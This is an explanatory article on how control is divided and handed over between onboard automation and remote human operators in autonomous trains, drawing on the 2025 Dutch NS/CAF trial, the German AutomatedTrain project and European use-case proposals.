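# Shared control between onboard AI and remote human supervisors in autonomous trains

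## What is shared, and between whom?

On an autonomous train, onboard software controls the power and brakes, sensors monitor the track ahead, and no driver needs to touch the controls. On main lines, where such trains can meet road traffic, trespassers and fallen trees, developers do not yet rely on the software alone. They add a *remote operator*, a person in a distant control room (the *remote operation centre*) who can watch the train, stop it, correct it or drive it over a video and data link. Shared control is the division of authority between the software and the remote operator, and the rules for passing control between them.

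Much of the interest in remote supervision comes from a shortage of drivers. The number of train drivers in Germany rose by 45 per cent between 2013 and 2023, yet according to Deine Bahn (2025), a trade magazine, staff shortages still caused almost two per cent of all trains to be cancelled in 2023. If one person could look after several trains from a desk, or move empty trains around a depot without walking to each of them, the same workforce could handle more trains.

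### Permission, protection and driving

A train may move only where it has permission. The *dispatcher*, the infrastructure manager's traffic controller, sets a route. The interlocking, safety logic that blocks conflicting routes, locks the points along it. The signalling system then issues a *movement authority*, permission to run as far as a stated point. Under Level 2 of the European Train Control System (ETCS), the common European standard, the train receives this authority by radio.

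*Automatic train protection* (ATP) enforces these limits. It brakes a train that exceeds its permitted speed or, in fuller versions, would run past the end of its movement authority. A train that slows at a steady rate *a* needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop from speed *v*, so at a distance *d* from the end of its authority, the onboard computer allows a speed of at most √(2*ad*). Real systems add margins for gradients, the delay before the brakes take effect and errors in the measured position. If the train exceeds the resulting limit, the computer applies the brakes, whoever is driving.

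*Automatic train operation* (ATO) drives the train within those limits, applying power and brakes to keep to the timetable and stop at the right place on the platform. *Railroads as Cyber-Physical Systems* (Athar, Kamal and colleagues, 2026) describes ATO as a layer operating within the limits that ATP enforces, with a further system regulating traffic across trains. With this layering, a fault in the ATO software should make the train less punctual, while ATP guards against a collision.

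Neither layer can detect obstacles such as a tree across the rails or a person on the track. A movement authority does not include this information, and on an ordinary railway the driver watches for such obstacles.

### The Grades of Automation

Railways use the *Grades of Automation* (GoA), a scale from 0 to 4, to describe how much staff still do. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (Hunter, McDermid and Burton, 2024) traces the scale to IEC 62290-1, an international standard that sorts railways by who is responsible for which task. The standard covers urban guided transport and was written well after the first automated metros opened. Main-line railways adopted the scale later. Athar and colleagues break it down by task as follows.

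| Grade | What the technical system does | What staff keep |
|---|---|---|
| GoA0 | None of the tasks listed here; the train runs on sight | Safe separation, speed, driving, lookout, doors, emergencies |
| GoA1 | Secures the route and enforces safe speed (ATP) | Driving, lookout, doors, emergencies |
| GoA2 | Also applies power and brakes (ATO) | Lookout, doors, emergencies; a driver supervises from the cab |
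| GoA3 | Also watches the track for obstacles and people | Doors and emergencies; an attendant rides along, but no driver |
| GoA4 | Also works the doors and handles emergencies | Nothing that requires staff on board |

On a main line, the hard step is from GoA2 to GoA3, because sensors replace a person in watching the track ahead. European rules do not yet cover this step. *ATO GoA3/4 in the Czech Republic* (Kampík, 2026) places the existing specifications for ATO over ETCS at GoA2.

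The scale also omits the remote operator. At GoA4 it assigns even emergencies to the system. *Automation in Railway*, by researchers at the German Aerospace Center, predicts a new role at both GoA3 and GoA4 for a person who can drive the train from a control room when something disrupts normal running, with help from the attendant if there is one. A train can therefore run at GoA4, with nobody aboard, and still depend on a person several times a day, and the grade does not show how often or for what.

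### The parties and their work

Four parties can take part in running an autonomous train. The *onboard automation* is all the software that drives the train, perceives its surroundings and manages the mission, including any parts trained on data. The remote operator supervises the train and can intervene. The dispatcher decides where trains may go. The fourth party is a person on board. In GoA3 service, this is an attendant who looks after doors and passengers. In most trials, it is a *safety driver*, a qualified driver who can override both the automation and the remote operator.

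The remote operator and the dispatcher may sit in the same building, but their powers differ. The dispatcher cannot drive a train but can hold it by withholding its movement authority. The remote operator can apply the train's brakes but cannot extend that authority.

Remote operators' tasks vary a good deal, and road transport has the clearest vocabulary for them. *Exploring Remote Operation of Heavy Vehicles* (Andersson, Rizgary and colleagues, 2023) divides the work into assessment, assistance and remote driving. In the study, 15 employees of the truck maker Scania supervised a simulated fleet of ten self-driving trucks. Assessment meant following the fleet and reading its error messages, with information flowing only from truck to human. Assistance began when a truck met a bathtub in the road and requested permission to cross the lane marking; the participant checked the camera picture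 and agreed, and the truck did the steering. Remote driving began when a large puddle left the sensors unable to confirm that the road was safe, and the participant took over the driving. The researchers expected assessment to be continuous, assistance occasional, and remote driving rare but critical.

On a railway, watching means following a train's position, speed and fault reports. Helping the train decide might mean checking an object on the track through the front camera and clearing the train to continue. *Remote driving* means controlling the power and brakes directly. Railway projects usually combine watching with the ability to stop or correct the train, which is called *remote supervision* here.

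The three kinds of work make different demands. A person can take half a minute to grant a permission but cannot look away while driving by video. Andersson and colleagues had expected switching between tasks to be tiring, but their participants found it a natural part of the job and said the effort came from the problems themselves. This is only mildly encouraging, because the sessions lasted about an hour and a half and most of the participants already worked on automated or remotely operated trucks.

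### Mixed-initiative control

The term *mixed-initiative* comes from research on dialogue between people and computers. Jaime Carbonell used it in 1970 for SCHOLAR, a program that taught the geography of South America. Earlier teaching programs asked the student questions and waited for answers, while SCHOLAR also let the student interrupt with questions. In 1999 James Allen extended the idea from conversation to joint tasks in general, in which each party contributes what it does best when it is useful, and neither leads throughout.

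Eric Horvitz gave a decision rule the same year in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. His example was LookOut, a program that scanned a user's e-mail and could open a calendar entry when a message seemed to propose a meeting. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted this, then acted, asked or did nothing, whichever had the highest expected value. Without the option to ask, the machine should act when the probability that action is right exceeds *F*/(*F* + *M*), where *F* is the loss from acting wrongly and *M* the loss from wrongly doing nothing.

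Applied to a train, the rule demands much less certainty for stopping than for restarting. Suppose that hitting an obstacle is 99 times as bad as a needless stop. The software should then brake whenever it estimates the chance of an obstacle at more than 1 per cent. A mistaken restart could cause a collision, so the software should set off again only when it estimates the chance that the track is clear at more than 99 per cent. Software that is good enough to stop a train by itself may therefore be far from good enough to restart it.

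Robotics researchers added the question of who may switch modes. In *Mixed-Initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robots* (2021), Manolis Chiou, Nick Hawes and Rustam Stolkin studied a robot that could either navigate by itself or follow a joystick. Under what they call human-initiative control, only the operator may switch modes. Under mixed-initiative control, the robot's software may also do so, for example when progress towards the goal falls too far behind what an expert would achieve.

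The same distinction separates ordinary ATO from the arrangements that matter here. A GoA2 driver presses a button to let the software drive and can take over again at will, so the automation is a tool that a human switches on. In *mixed-initiative control*, either the machine or the human may start, interrupt, correct or hand over a task, according to agreed rules. ATP also intervenes on its own, but it does not count as a partner in this sense because it limits both parties and never drives the train.

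AutomatedTrain, a German research project that ran from July 2023 to September 2026, shows what such rules look like. DB InfraGO, which runs Deutsche Bahn's tracks, coordinated it with eight partners. The project aimed to run empty trains between their sidings and their first or last station with nobody driving. *AutomatedTrain* (2025), by Germany's rail digitalisation programme, Digitale Schiene Deutschland, describes how the train is designed to operate. The train receives its mission, tests its own systems and brakes, and reports to the control centre. Once it has a movement authority, it starts by itself. If its sensors find something on the track, the software calculates the braking distance and, depending on which zone the object is in, sounds the horn, brakes normally or makes an emergency stop. The train then reports what it found and where, and waits for a person in the control centre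 to decide what happens next.

Either side may stop this train, but only the human side may let it continue after an automatic stop. The developers argue that a human can judge the situation more reliably and get the train moving sooner than current technology can. This reasoning is similar to Horvitz's rule.

### What makes a train a special case

A train cannot steer around obstacles, so whoever controls it can only speed up, hold speed, slow down or sound the horn. This makes driving a train far simpler than driving a car, and the task would suit remote control well if trains did not take so long to stop.

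Trains need long distances to stop because steel wheels grip steel rails poorly. At a deceleration of 0.7 metres per second squared, a plausible figure for ordinary braking, a train needs almost 1,100 metres to stop from 140 km/h and about 90 metres from 40 km/h. At line speed, the train may therefore have to start braking for an obstacle before a camera or a human eye can make it out. At depot speed, the software can stop the train within the range of its sensors, which largely explains why so many projects begin in depots.

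The other major difference from road vehicles is the separate protection layer. A working full ATP system prevents a train from running past the end of its movement authority, even if the remote operator is confused or the ATO software has an error. The AutomatedTrain designers could leave collisions with other trains out of their obstacle detection because they assumed ETCS in its full-supervision mode. The software and the remote operator are left to share mostly what ATP cannot detect: objects, people, faults on the train and passengers in trouble.

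Railway engineers have also long stopped trains by default when something goes wrong. Athar and colleagues describe a stopped train and a signal at danger as the conservative states into which fail-safe design moves the system. This default helps with shared control because a train that loses its data link, or whose software encounters something unfamiliar, can brake and wait for a human.

But stopping is not always safe. A burning train should leave a tunnel before it halts, and passengers cannot easily get off on a bridge without a walkway. A train standing across a level crossing blocks the road to ambulances. An electric train that halts in a neutral section, a short stretch of overhead line without power, may be unable to move off again. AutomatedTrain excluded level crossings and neutral sections from its scenario. Passengers stranded for hours in heat or darkness may force the doors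 and climb down onto the track, which is dangerous. Attackers can also exploit the ability to stop trains. Athar and colleagues recount that in Poland in 2023 someone halted trains by transmitting the railway's radio-stop command, which had no authentication. A remote operator is therefore needed at least as much to get stopped trains moving again as to stop them.

### Where trains drive themselves at the end of 2026

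Driverless trains are routine on closed lines. Metros have run them for decades on tracks they share with no other traffic, and the fleet is still growing. Bahnblogstelle's *Erster Siemens-Metrozug für Flughafenlinie in Sydney eingetroffen* (2026) reports that the first of twelve fully automated trains for Sydney's new airport line arrived in August. Mining companies also run driverless ore trains on remote private railways, most famously in Western Australia.

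Automated main-line trains in daily service still have a driver in the cab. Hamburg's suburban railway presented ATO over ETCS in 2021, on tracks that its automated trains share with others. Siemens planned driverless running there only for the turn-back at Bergedorf station, after the passengers had left. Finland's first automated run on an ETCS main line took place in March 2026, according to Siemens Mobility's *Siemens Demonstrates the Nordic Region's First Automated Train Drive* (2026). Trials without a driver have mostly used empty trains over short distances. According to Claij's *Siemens toont haalbaarheid van volledig autonome trein* (2026), the Dutch operator NS and the manufacturer CAF ran an empty passenger train between a yard and Groningen station in 2023; a further Dutch trial, in 2025, compared several ways of sharing control on one train. Siemens Mobility and Deutsche Bahn's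 *Consortium Develops Secure Remote Control with AI-based Obstacle Detection* (2025) announced a project to move an ICE 4 high-speed train by remote control inside a Cologne depot.

Two announcements from the late summer of 2026 seemed to go further, and both shrink somewhat beside the developers' and operators' own details.

The AutomatedTrain partners presented their results on 8 September at a freight operator's site in Berlin-Spandau. In Siemens' *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel*, the company's head of rail infrastructure, Marc Ludwig, concluded that fully automated driving "in open rail systems is feasible", and Claij reported a demonstration on regular infrastructure. The partners' handbook, Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain* (2026), gives the conditions: a protected environment, track with ETCS, a top speed of 40 km/h and a safety driver on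 board. The Siemens train ran from a siding to a platform at the company's test centre in Wegberg-Wildenrath, and it could switch from GoA4 to GoA2 so that a driver could take it into service. A second train ran on the public network around Stuttgart, but only in shadow mode, with its obstacle detection watching the track but not influencing the driving. The project has shown that the whole chain works, from waking the train to parking it again, but has not shown a train driving itself among ordinary traffic.

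Moscow's self-driving train is undergoing trials, though Sputnik's headline of 9 August 2026, "Russia Puts Fully Self-Driving Train on Open City Rails", could be mistaken for news of a regular service. *В Москве начали тестировать полностью беспилотный поезд "Ласточка"* (Мамаев, 2026) reports that the developer, the railway research institute NIIAS, has begun testing the Lastochka, a suburban electric train, at the fourth level of automation on the Moscow Central Circle. One remote operator is to watch up to four trains and will be able to brake them, work their doors and air conditioning, and raise or lower the pantographs that collect their current. The article does not list remote driving among the operator's controls.

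The Lastochka that carries passengers has run since August 2024 at what Russian Railways calls the third level. It still has a driver in the cab to monitor the train and work the doors, according to the company's press service in Агентство «Москва»'s *Десять поездов МЦК планируется оснастить беспилотным управлением до конца года* (2026). Its equipment is GoA3, since neural networks assess the situation and the automation acts on the result, but its staffing is closer to GoA2. The 200,000 kilometres it has covered are therefore evidence about automation with a driver at hand, and provide little evidence of how the train would manage with only a remote operator.

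Russian Railways intends to close that gap. *РЖД назвали срок запуска полностью беспилотной «Ласточки» на МЦК* (Соколова, 2026) reports that the company's head, Oleg Belozerov, has promised a fully driverless Lastochka on the Circle in 2027. The larger plan for that year is more cautious. *РЖД хотят сделать частично беспилотными половину поездов "Ласточка" на МЦК* (Москва 24, 2026) reports that by early December the company wanted half of the line's Lastochkas at the third level.

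## Who may do what while the train drives itself?

Designers have to set rules for each system on who may start a train, who may stop it, and whose command counts when two conflict, since the grade of automation does not settle these questions. A Dutch trial in the summer of 2025 shows such rules in unusual detail, because the national operator NS and the manufacturer CAF ran the same train under three different divisions of authority.

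### One train, three modes

The train was a Sprinter New Generation, an NS regional train retrofitted with cameras, a 5G router and new control software. It ran on eight kilometres of double track between Hengelo and Enschede, in the eastern Netherlands, and in the yards beside the two stations. Regional, intercity, international and freight trains share the line, which has a speed limit of 125 km/h and three level crossings. The remote operator sat about 120 km away, in a room with covered windows at the NS head office in Utrecht, at a desk modelled on the train's cab. According to CAF's *Remote Train Operation*, NS developed this control station and CAF supplied its software.

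A safety driver, a test ride supervisor and a test leader were always on board. The safety driver and the supervisor could both stop the run, but the test leader had no authority over safety. Dutch yards do not have ETCS, so the train ran under ATB, the older national protection system, and a person or a machine had to read the trackside signals.

In the first mode, remote driving, the remote operator did nearly everything a driver in the cab would do. *Results of GoA1 remote controlled stabling* (Braakman, Lammers and colleagues, 2025) reports 92 such runs. The desk in Utrecht had controls for power, brakes, horn, pantograph and parking brake, and for recovering the train after an ATB intervention. It could not run a brake test, so the safety driver did that beforehand. The desk also had a dead-man's device, which a driver must keep operating to prove they are alert. It was a button instead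 of the usual pedal, and it caused so many unintended emergency stops on the first day that the team moved the task back to the train, where the safety driver took it over.

The second mode combined remote supervision with GoA2. ATO handled power, coasting and braking. The remote operator pressed a button to engage it, watched the track by video, and confirmed or corrected signal readings when the software was unsure. ATO disengaged after each station stop, and the operator had to press the button again. Using the remote brake also disengaged it. In *Results of remotely monitored stabling*, Braakman, Lammers and colleagues (2026) report trying each procedure at least three times, but with only two remote operators, both of whom already knew the system well.

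In the third mode, autonomous GoA4, the train worked through a *mission profile*, a list of tasks such as driving to a stated point, coupling to another train, changing cabs or shutting down. The test team wrote the list in advance. *Results of automatically stabling a train* (Braakman, Lammers and colleagues, 2026) reports 49 autonomous runs between June and September 2025, covering about 392 km in 9 hours and 45 minutes.

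Remote operators took part only in dedicated tests within this campaign. In those tests, they could use what the team calls *supervised GoA4*, in which the remote operator receives live video and data from the self-driving train and can pull the brake lever if the desk is in remote-control mode. To drive the train onwards, the operator must first stop it and switch to remote driving. Braakman and colleagues compare supervised GoA4 to a remotely supervised GoA3, but the comparison is loose because GoA3 assumes an attendant on board.

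| Task | Remote driving | Remotely supervised GoA2 | Autonomous GoA4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting | Remote operator | Remote operator, by engaging ATO | Mission software, from its task list |
| Applying power | Remote operator | ATO | ATO |
| Ordinary braking | Remote operator | ATO | ATO |
| Reading signals | Remote operator, by video | Camera software; remote operator confirms doubtful readings | Camera software |
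| Watching for obstacles | Remote operator, by video | Remote operator, by video | Camera software |
| Who else may brake | ATB, safety driver | ATB, safety driver, remote operator | ATB, safety driver, mission software; remote operator in supervised GoA4 |

The last column describes the design, which the trial did not fully achieve. The safety driver carried out the cab checks, entered the train's running number after each change of cab and did the brake tests after uncoupling. When the train could no longer determine its position, or did not resume automatic running after the stop at Enschede Kennispark, the safety driver moved it manually until the software could continue.

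### From camera to brake

In GoA4, software has to watch the track in place of a driver. On one test train, a stereo camera supplied ten pairs of images a second, and a neural network detected people, trains, buffer stops and road vehicles in them. It had no category for fallen trees or rocks. The software calculated the distance to each object from the difference between the two images in a pair. A second model estimated the course of the track as far as the next set of points, so the software could work out how far each object was from the rails. The train also carried a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, but the team doubted its reliability and left it out of the moving tests.

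The *mission module*, officially the Automatic Processing Module, receives each object's type and position. It corrects the distance for processing delay, subtracts a safety margin, and then checks whether the object falls into one of three zones. The *track zone* lies inside the track, the *near-track zone* extends up to half a metre outside it, and the *protection zone* up to a metre and a half. The train stops for an object in the track or near-track zone but only slows down for one in the protection zone.

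The mission module usually leaves the braking to ATO. It converts the nearest object in the track or near-track zone into an artificial end of movement authority, and an object in the protection zone into a temporary speed limit. A software adaptor compares these with the signals and speed signs ahead and passes the stricter limits to ATO. ATO then brakes as it would for a red signal.

Suppose the next red signal is 400 metres away and the camera detects a person on the track at 60 metres. The adaptor replaces the 400-metre limit with one of 60 metres or less. At its full braking rate of 1.1 metres per second squared, the train can stop within 60 metres from a speed of up to about 41 km/h, using the formula √(2*ad*) and ignoring reaction time. ATO needs no information about the person, so the engineers could add obstacle detection without changing the driving software.

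If an object comes within 15 metres, the mission module bypasses ATO and requests the full-service brake, the strongest ordinary braking. The type of object also matters, because a buffer stop can mean that the journey is complete, and a train standing ahead may be the one the mission profile lists for coupling.

Once the camera stops detecting the object, the restriction ends after a holding time that keeps the train from starting too early. No human has to approve this. In the German AutomatedTrain project, a person handles the restart. The Dutch rule keeps traffic moving with less human work, but it relies far more on the detector, because the software will treat the track as clear if the camera stops detecting a person who is still there.

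Braakman and colleagues tested the chain in good weather at 20 km/h, including at least ten runs with a mannequin. After some early faults that required the safety driver to step in, the train stopped at least 15 metres short of obstacles, and the team recorded none that it missed. It also reacted needlessly to people standing behind the safety line on platforms and, in curves, to trains on the next track.

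These results do not extend to the open line. In static tests, the stereo camera consistently detected people up to 50 metres away, and trains and buffer stops up to 70 metres away. The team calculated that a train travelling at 34 km/h can stop within 50 metres, allowing one second for the system to react. The trains went much faster between stations, although the team gives the top speed as 80 km/h in one place and 125 km/h in another. A train travelling at 80 km/h needs 247 metres to stop, so if the camera first detected a person at 50 metres, the train would still be travelling at about 75 km/h when it reached them.

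On most of the route, then, the software was driving but could not have kept an adequate lookout, and any protection against hitting people or cars on the track came from the safety driver and the crossing barriers. The team suggests trackside sensors for level crossings and curves, and raises the possibility of a 30 km/h limit where the limit isn't already lower. That speed might be tolerable for moving an empty train, but hardly on a busy main line.

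### What ends autonomous running

Before and during every movement in GoA4, the mission module checks four conditions:

- It has a connection to the perception system.
- It has a connection to the positioning system.
- The positioning system has placed the train relative to a known reference point.
- Nobody has activated a cab to take manual control, either on the train or in Utrecht.

If any of these fails, the autonomous state ends, and the train's control computer is designed to apply the emergency brake unless a human is taking over. Three lesser faults lead to a full-service brake request: a perception system that is still connected but no longer works properly, a faulty data message, or ATO dropping out while the train is moving. Braakman and colleagues are inconsistent about how hard the train brakes when a condition fails, because they specify emergency braking but report full-service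 braking in their tests of this procedure with a fault in the perception computer and a positioning error. The train stopped in both cases, and after the positioning error it could not move again until it had a valid position.

The list does not include the data link to Utrecht. In remote driving, the train applies the full-service brake if it receives no valid signal from the remote operation centre for two seconds, and a lost control connection also stops a train under remotely supervised GoA2. An autonomous train can carry on without the link, as it had to whenever nobody was at the desk. This is sensible for a train with a working lookout, since poor mobile coverage should not strand it, but the remote operator's brake could stop working while the train keeps running. The published rules do not make clear whether supervised GoA4 treats the loss of the link as a reason to stop, which anyone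 relying on the remote operator as a safeguard would need to know.

### Whose command prevails

The train's control computer can receive the same command from the cab, from ATO or from Utrecht, so it needs an order of priority. In the Dutch trial the order was:

1. **Train protection.** If ATB intervenes, no driver or software can override the braking.
2. **The local driver.** Any brake lever on the train overrides the remote operator at any time, and a local driver can take full control by inserting the cab key.
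3. **The remote operator.** Remote braking disengages ATO in GoA2 and interrupts the mission in GoA4.
4. **The onboard automation.** It drives for as long as nobody above it intervenes.

Braakman and colleagues state the first two ranks as design principles. The order of the last two follows from how the modes work. The emergency brake button on the train was separate from this software. The team left its wiring unchanged and checked it after every modification.

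The designers rank the local driver above the remote one for two reasons. The person on board sees and feels the train most accurately and can act on it most directly, at least until engineers have fully validated the video and control channels. The remote connection can also break or slow down, so the train must monitor it and have a safe response ready.

Further testing might remove the first reason, but it won't prevent every mobile network failure. In a driverless service, the remote operator also takes the second place in the order, because no one else is there to hold it. The operator still has a limited view and a fragile link, and no one on the train can compensate for them.

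The mission module brakes for obstacles only in the GoA4 state, and a remote operator who activates the remote cab ends that state. As far as the design shows, the operator then loses the software's obstacle monitoring as well as its driving. None of the three modes has the human drive while the software monitors for obstacles, which would be a closer form of sharing.

### Many may brake, one may apply power

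During supervised GoA4, only ATO can make the train go faster, but ATO, ATB, the safety driver, the remote operator and the mission module can all slow or stop it.

Under an idealised rule, any party can brake the train, but only the party that holds control can apply power. Let *b*ᵢ be the braking that party *i* requests, and let *h* be the party that currently holds control. The train applies the largest *b*ᵢ, so several parties can request braking at once. It applies the power that *h* requests only if every *b*ᵢ is zero. Power is restricted to one party because, if two could each apply it, neither could be sure that releasing the lever would let the train slow down.

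The Dutch team added safeguards for the moments when this rule was most likely to fail. A remote operator could take control only if no local driver held it. After a lost connection, the operator could regain control only with the desk's lever at zero, so that a forgotten power setting would not make the train surge forward.

Each additional party that can brake the train makes it more likely that someone will catch a danger, but also that the train will stop needlessly. If four parties each independently caused a needless stop on 2 per cent of runs, about 8 per cent of runs would include at least one. The dead-man's button in Utrecht shows how quickly such stops can become intolerable. On a quiet siding they delay the train by a few minutes, but on a line as busy as Hengelo to Enschede they also delay the trains behind.

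### The European architecture and an Italian alternative

The Dutch system follows a reference architecture developed through several projects by Europe's Rail, the European Union's railway research partnership. The architecture divides the onboard automation into a driving module (ATO proper), a mission module, a repository for route and mission data, and a perception module. The Dutch team added adaptors because its test permit did not allow changes to the train's ETCS computer and because the line used ATB.

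*Safety analysis for ATO functions* (Europe's Rail, 2026) warns that failures in the driving module, the mission module or the repository can lead to accidents with multiple fatalities. The traditional layering of ATO under train protection is therefore less reassuring, because once the software also handles departures, obstacles and incidents, train protection cannot catch all of its faults.

The architecture is not yet a binding standard. The European Union Agency for Railways includes operational requirements for GoA3 and GoA4 for information only (ERA, 2024). Europe's Rail's *Testing scenarios and Regional line demonstrations planning* (2026) names a common specification for systems up to GoA4 as the official reference for its demonstrators. The demonstrators' builders proposed interim solutions where the specification had gaps.

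The human's role is even less settled. Inzirillo, Le Maguet and colleagues (2023), in *Documentation of use cases for Remote Driving*, wrote 47 use cases in which the remote operator's involvement ranges from observing a train to controlling it fully. They expected the remote operator to take full control when the automation degrades. Funke (2026), in *ATO Onboard and Remote Supervision & Control strict formal model demonstrator*, still found no common definition of remote train operation, so he proposed one. His model for freight trains also separates the roles of remote operator and remote supervisor, which the Dutch trial gave to one person.

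An Italian project started from the same architecture but divided control somewhat differently. *Demo specifications* (Bruzzo, Filippini and colleagues, 2024) describes planned tests of a hybrid regional train on the San Donato ring, a closed test circuit in Bologna. In the controlling state, the remote operator has power, doors, pantograph and the other controls. In the monitoring state, the operator has only the brakes and the horn, but these work independently of whoever is driving. Power follows a stricter rule. Only one cab, real or virtual, may be active at a time, and the active cab can change only at a standstill.

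Under the Italian plan the remote brake is always available as a safeguard, while in the Dutch supervised mode it works only after someone has selected remote control at the desk. The Italian rule helps in an emergency, because a person who sees a child on the track need not first check which mode the desk is in. The horn is also useful, since it may clear the track when the train cannot brake in time. However, these specifications were written before the tests, so they are not evidence of how well the arrangement works.

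### Is a person who can only brake sharing control?

One might object that none of this is shared control. While an autonomous train is moving, the remote operator cannot start it, set its speed or choose where it goes. The operator can brake, but so can a passenger with an emergency handle, and nobody would say that passengers share in driving the train.

Bruzzo and colleagues come closest to offering a reply from designers. They describe the monitoring human as a supervisor of the train's movement who can command the brakes, "similar to ATP". This comparison concedes a good deal, because automatic train protection (ATP) does not share control in the mixed-initiative sense, and a remote operator whose role is really similar would only be a safeguard.

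Road transport has a broader definition. FAME's *Remote driving* (2025), an entry in a European taxonomy of automated road transport, defines remote driving as performing part or all of the driving task in real time, and includes braking in that task. By this definition, a remote operator is driving while braking, but that doesn't establish whether the operator has enough influence over the journey.

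The better reply is that braking can lead to a human taking over the driving. ATP applies fixed limits, whereas a human can stop the train for something that no rule anticipated. During remotely supervised GoA2, one of the two Dutch operators braked for a red signal because ATO had not begun to do so. Braakman and colleagues note that this ATO tends to brake late, so it might still have stopped in time, but the operator did not have to wait to see whether it would. In GoA2, using the brake lever also ended automatic driving. In GoA4, remote operators stopped the train, switched to remote driving and continued the journey. They also switched to remote driving and continued after the automation had stopped the train by itself.

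Over a whole journey, the Dutch remote operator shares control with the onboard system, since either side can interrupt and the human can take over the driving. At any given moment in GoA4, though, the objection is right, because the operator can only monitor the train and stop it. This limit matters most when stopping is the wrong response. A remote operator who sees smoke in a tunnel cannot make an autonomous train keep going. Under the Dutch rules, the operator must stop it in the tunnel before driving it out.

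The objection is even stronger against designs that never let the remote operator drive, which may include Moscow's driverless Lastochka. If the automation failed between stations, the operator could hold the train safely but couldn't move it again until the software was working or a driver reached the train.

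## How does control pass to the remote operator and back?

*Handover* passes control of an autonomous train from the software to a human, and *handback* returns it. A handover can begin with a fault that ends autonomous running, a human's decision to step in, or a *takeover request*, which is a prompt from the software for a human to take control. The Dutch trial provides working rules for faults and human interventions. The European use cases by Inzirillo and colleagues cover takeover requests in the most detail, and are proposals for later projects to test.

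### Finding someone to take over

In the European proposals, a train registers with a remote operation centre before it needs help, so that somebody will receive its takeover request. It usually registers automatically as it approaches the centre's area, and it can register with several centres at once. Neighbouring centres have overlapping control areas, so one can pass a moving train to the next.

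Registration does not give anyone control. It makes the train visible to the centre's operators, who can then take one of three roles:

| Role | What the operator receives | What the operator may do |
|---|---|---|
| Observing | Position, speed, grade of automation, who is in control | Decide whether to start monitoring |
| Monitoring | Also video, sound, alarms and data from the train's systems | Brake, sound the horn, answer requests for help |
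| Controlling | The same information | Drive, with or without ATO |

Several operators can monitor a train, but only one can control it.

Suppose a car is stuck on a level crossing ahead of an autonomous train. The software handles the first warning itself. If the car is still there when the train arrives, the train brakes and sends an alarm to the operators monitoring the train. If nobody is monitoring, the centre needs a rule for who gets the alarm, which Inzirillo and colleagues call a *lost alarm policy*. The centre might forward the alarm to a supervisor, send it to an operator who has little to do, or ring everyone who is not already driving a train. The use cases leave this choice to each centre. Ringing everyone makes a quick answer likely, but each operator may assume someone else will respond.

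### The Dutch sequence

When the Dutch train is running autonomously, it has to stop before a remote operator can drive it. Braakman and colleagues give the rules for granting control, and their report on the autonomous runs describes the change of mode. Together they produce this sequence:

1. **Stop.** The remote operator pulls the brake lever, or the mission module ends the autonomous state and the train brakes.
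2. **Connection.** The operator logs in at the desk and selects the train. An operator who was already supervising has done this before the stop and has put the desk in *remote control* mode, in which its brake lever works.
3. **Checks.** The train grants a request for control only if the remote operation centre has proved its identity and has authorisation for the driver's profile, no local driver has control, and the connection is healthy.
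4. **Change of mode.** The operator switches from remote control to *remote driving*.
5. **Driving.** The operator drives by video, under the limits that train protection enforces.
6. **Handback.** The mission module can resume only when no cab is active, on the train or in Utrecht, and its other operating conditions hold.

Inzirillo and colleagues propose that the train itself check the remote operator's competence before each handover. This check on the driver's profile guards against honest mistakes as well as impostors. Drivers normally walk up to the train they are going to drive, but at a remote desk every train has the same controls and appears as a name in a list, so the researchers feared that operators might select trains they were not qualified to drive.

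On the Dutch train, the remote operator has to request control, while a local driver can take it directly with the cab key or a brake lever. Braakman and colleagues designed this arrangement for a trial with a safety driver, and they note that regular service might use requests in both directions.

The European proposals use requests in both directions. Reviewers pointed out that a railway may send a driver to a stranded train because remote control has failed, and that this driver should not have to wait for the remote operator's agreement. Inzirillo and colleagues did not settle whether opening a cab on a stationary train should be enough to take control.

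### The fallback test

In dedicated tests, remote operators took over and drove on both after interrupting an autonomous run themselves and after the mission module stopped the train because one of its operating conditions was no longer met. The second case is closer to what a driverless service would need, because the operator has to deal with a stop they did not initiate.

Braakman and colleagues do not report the number of attempts, the speeds at which the interventions began or how long the transfers took. The tests therefore show that the sequence can work, but not how reliably or quickly. The team also limited the tests to what it calls "happy flow" cases and did not set out to test failures or emergencies. Some faults occurred anyway, including one in the perception computer. A safety driver and engineers from CAF were on the train throughout.

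During the separate remote-driving campaign, Braakman and colleagues sometimes relied on the manufacturer, CAF, to let the desk contact the train and to reset the connection. An operator who takes over a stranded train at night may not have the manufacturer's engineers on call.

The operators in the fallback tests had completed a training programme and had already driven the train remotely. Braakman, van Schadewijk and Lammers (2026) describe the programme in *Training guidelines, operational guidelines and instructions, training material*. They based it partly on interviews with drivers who had spent 10 to 20 days operating trains remotely. Trainees received a written briefing, then spoken instruction from a trainer, and then drove three runs with the trainer beside them. All were qualified drivers with at least a year's experience of driving on their own.

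During the training, the trainee and the safety driver, who could both control the train, also spoke over a video call. The trainee announced signals, and the safety driver could compare them with the view from the cab. This precaution is useful during a handover because each person knows what the other believes about the track ahead, but a driverless train has nobody on board to make the comparison.

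Three runs are enough to practise the controls, and Braakman and colleagues found that trainees picked up the basic skills quickly. But in these remote driving runs, the safety driver handed over control of the power and brakes before departure. Taking over a train that has just stopped for an unknown reason also involves diagnosing the cause, which a driver would need to practise separately.

### Standstill or on the move?

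Stopping the train before the handover gives the remote operator time to study the pictures, read the fault messages and call the dispatcher. It also makes a mistake in selecting the train or the mode less dangerous.

Stopping delays the train. A train that brakes from 80 km/h at 1.1 metres per second squared and later accelerates back to that speed at 0.8 loses about 24 seconds compared with running at constant speed, plus the time it spends standing, which will usually be longer. The stopped train also occupies the track, so the trains behind may have to stop as well.

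In the remotely supervised GoA2 mode of the Dutch trial, the operator could take control while the train was moving, because using the remote brake disengaged ATO. This took only as long as moving a lever, and the operator's first command slowed the train. The operator was already watching the track, so no handover had to be arranged first. However, braking just to reduce speed slightly also ended automatic driving, and the operator then had to take over power and braking immediately.

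Inzirillo and colleagues propose a more gradual transfer from an autonomous train that is still moving:

1. The operator, who is already monitoring the train, presses a button to claim control.
2. The desk sends the maximum speed for which the operator has accreditation.
3. The train lowers that figure if visibility is poor or if the video is delayed or degraded.
4. If the train is going faster than the result, the software slows it down while keeping control.
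5. Control passes to the operator, with ATO still driving and obstacle detection still able to stop the train.

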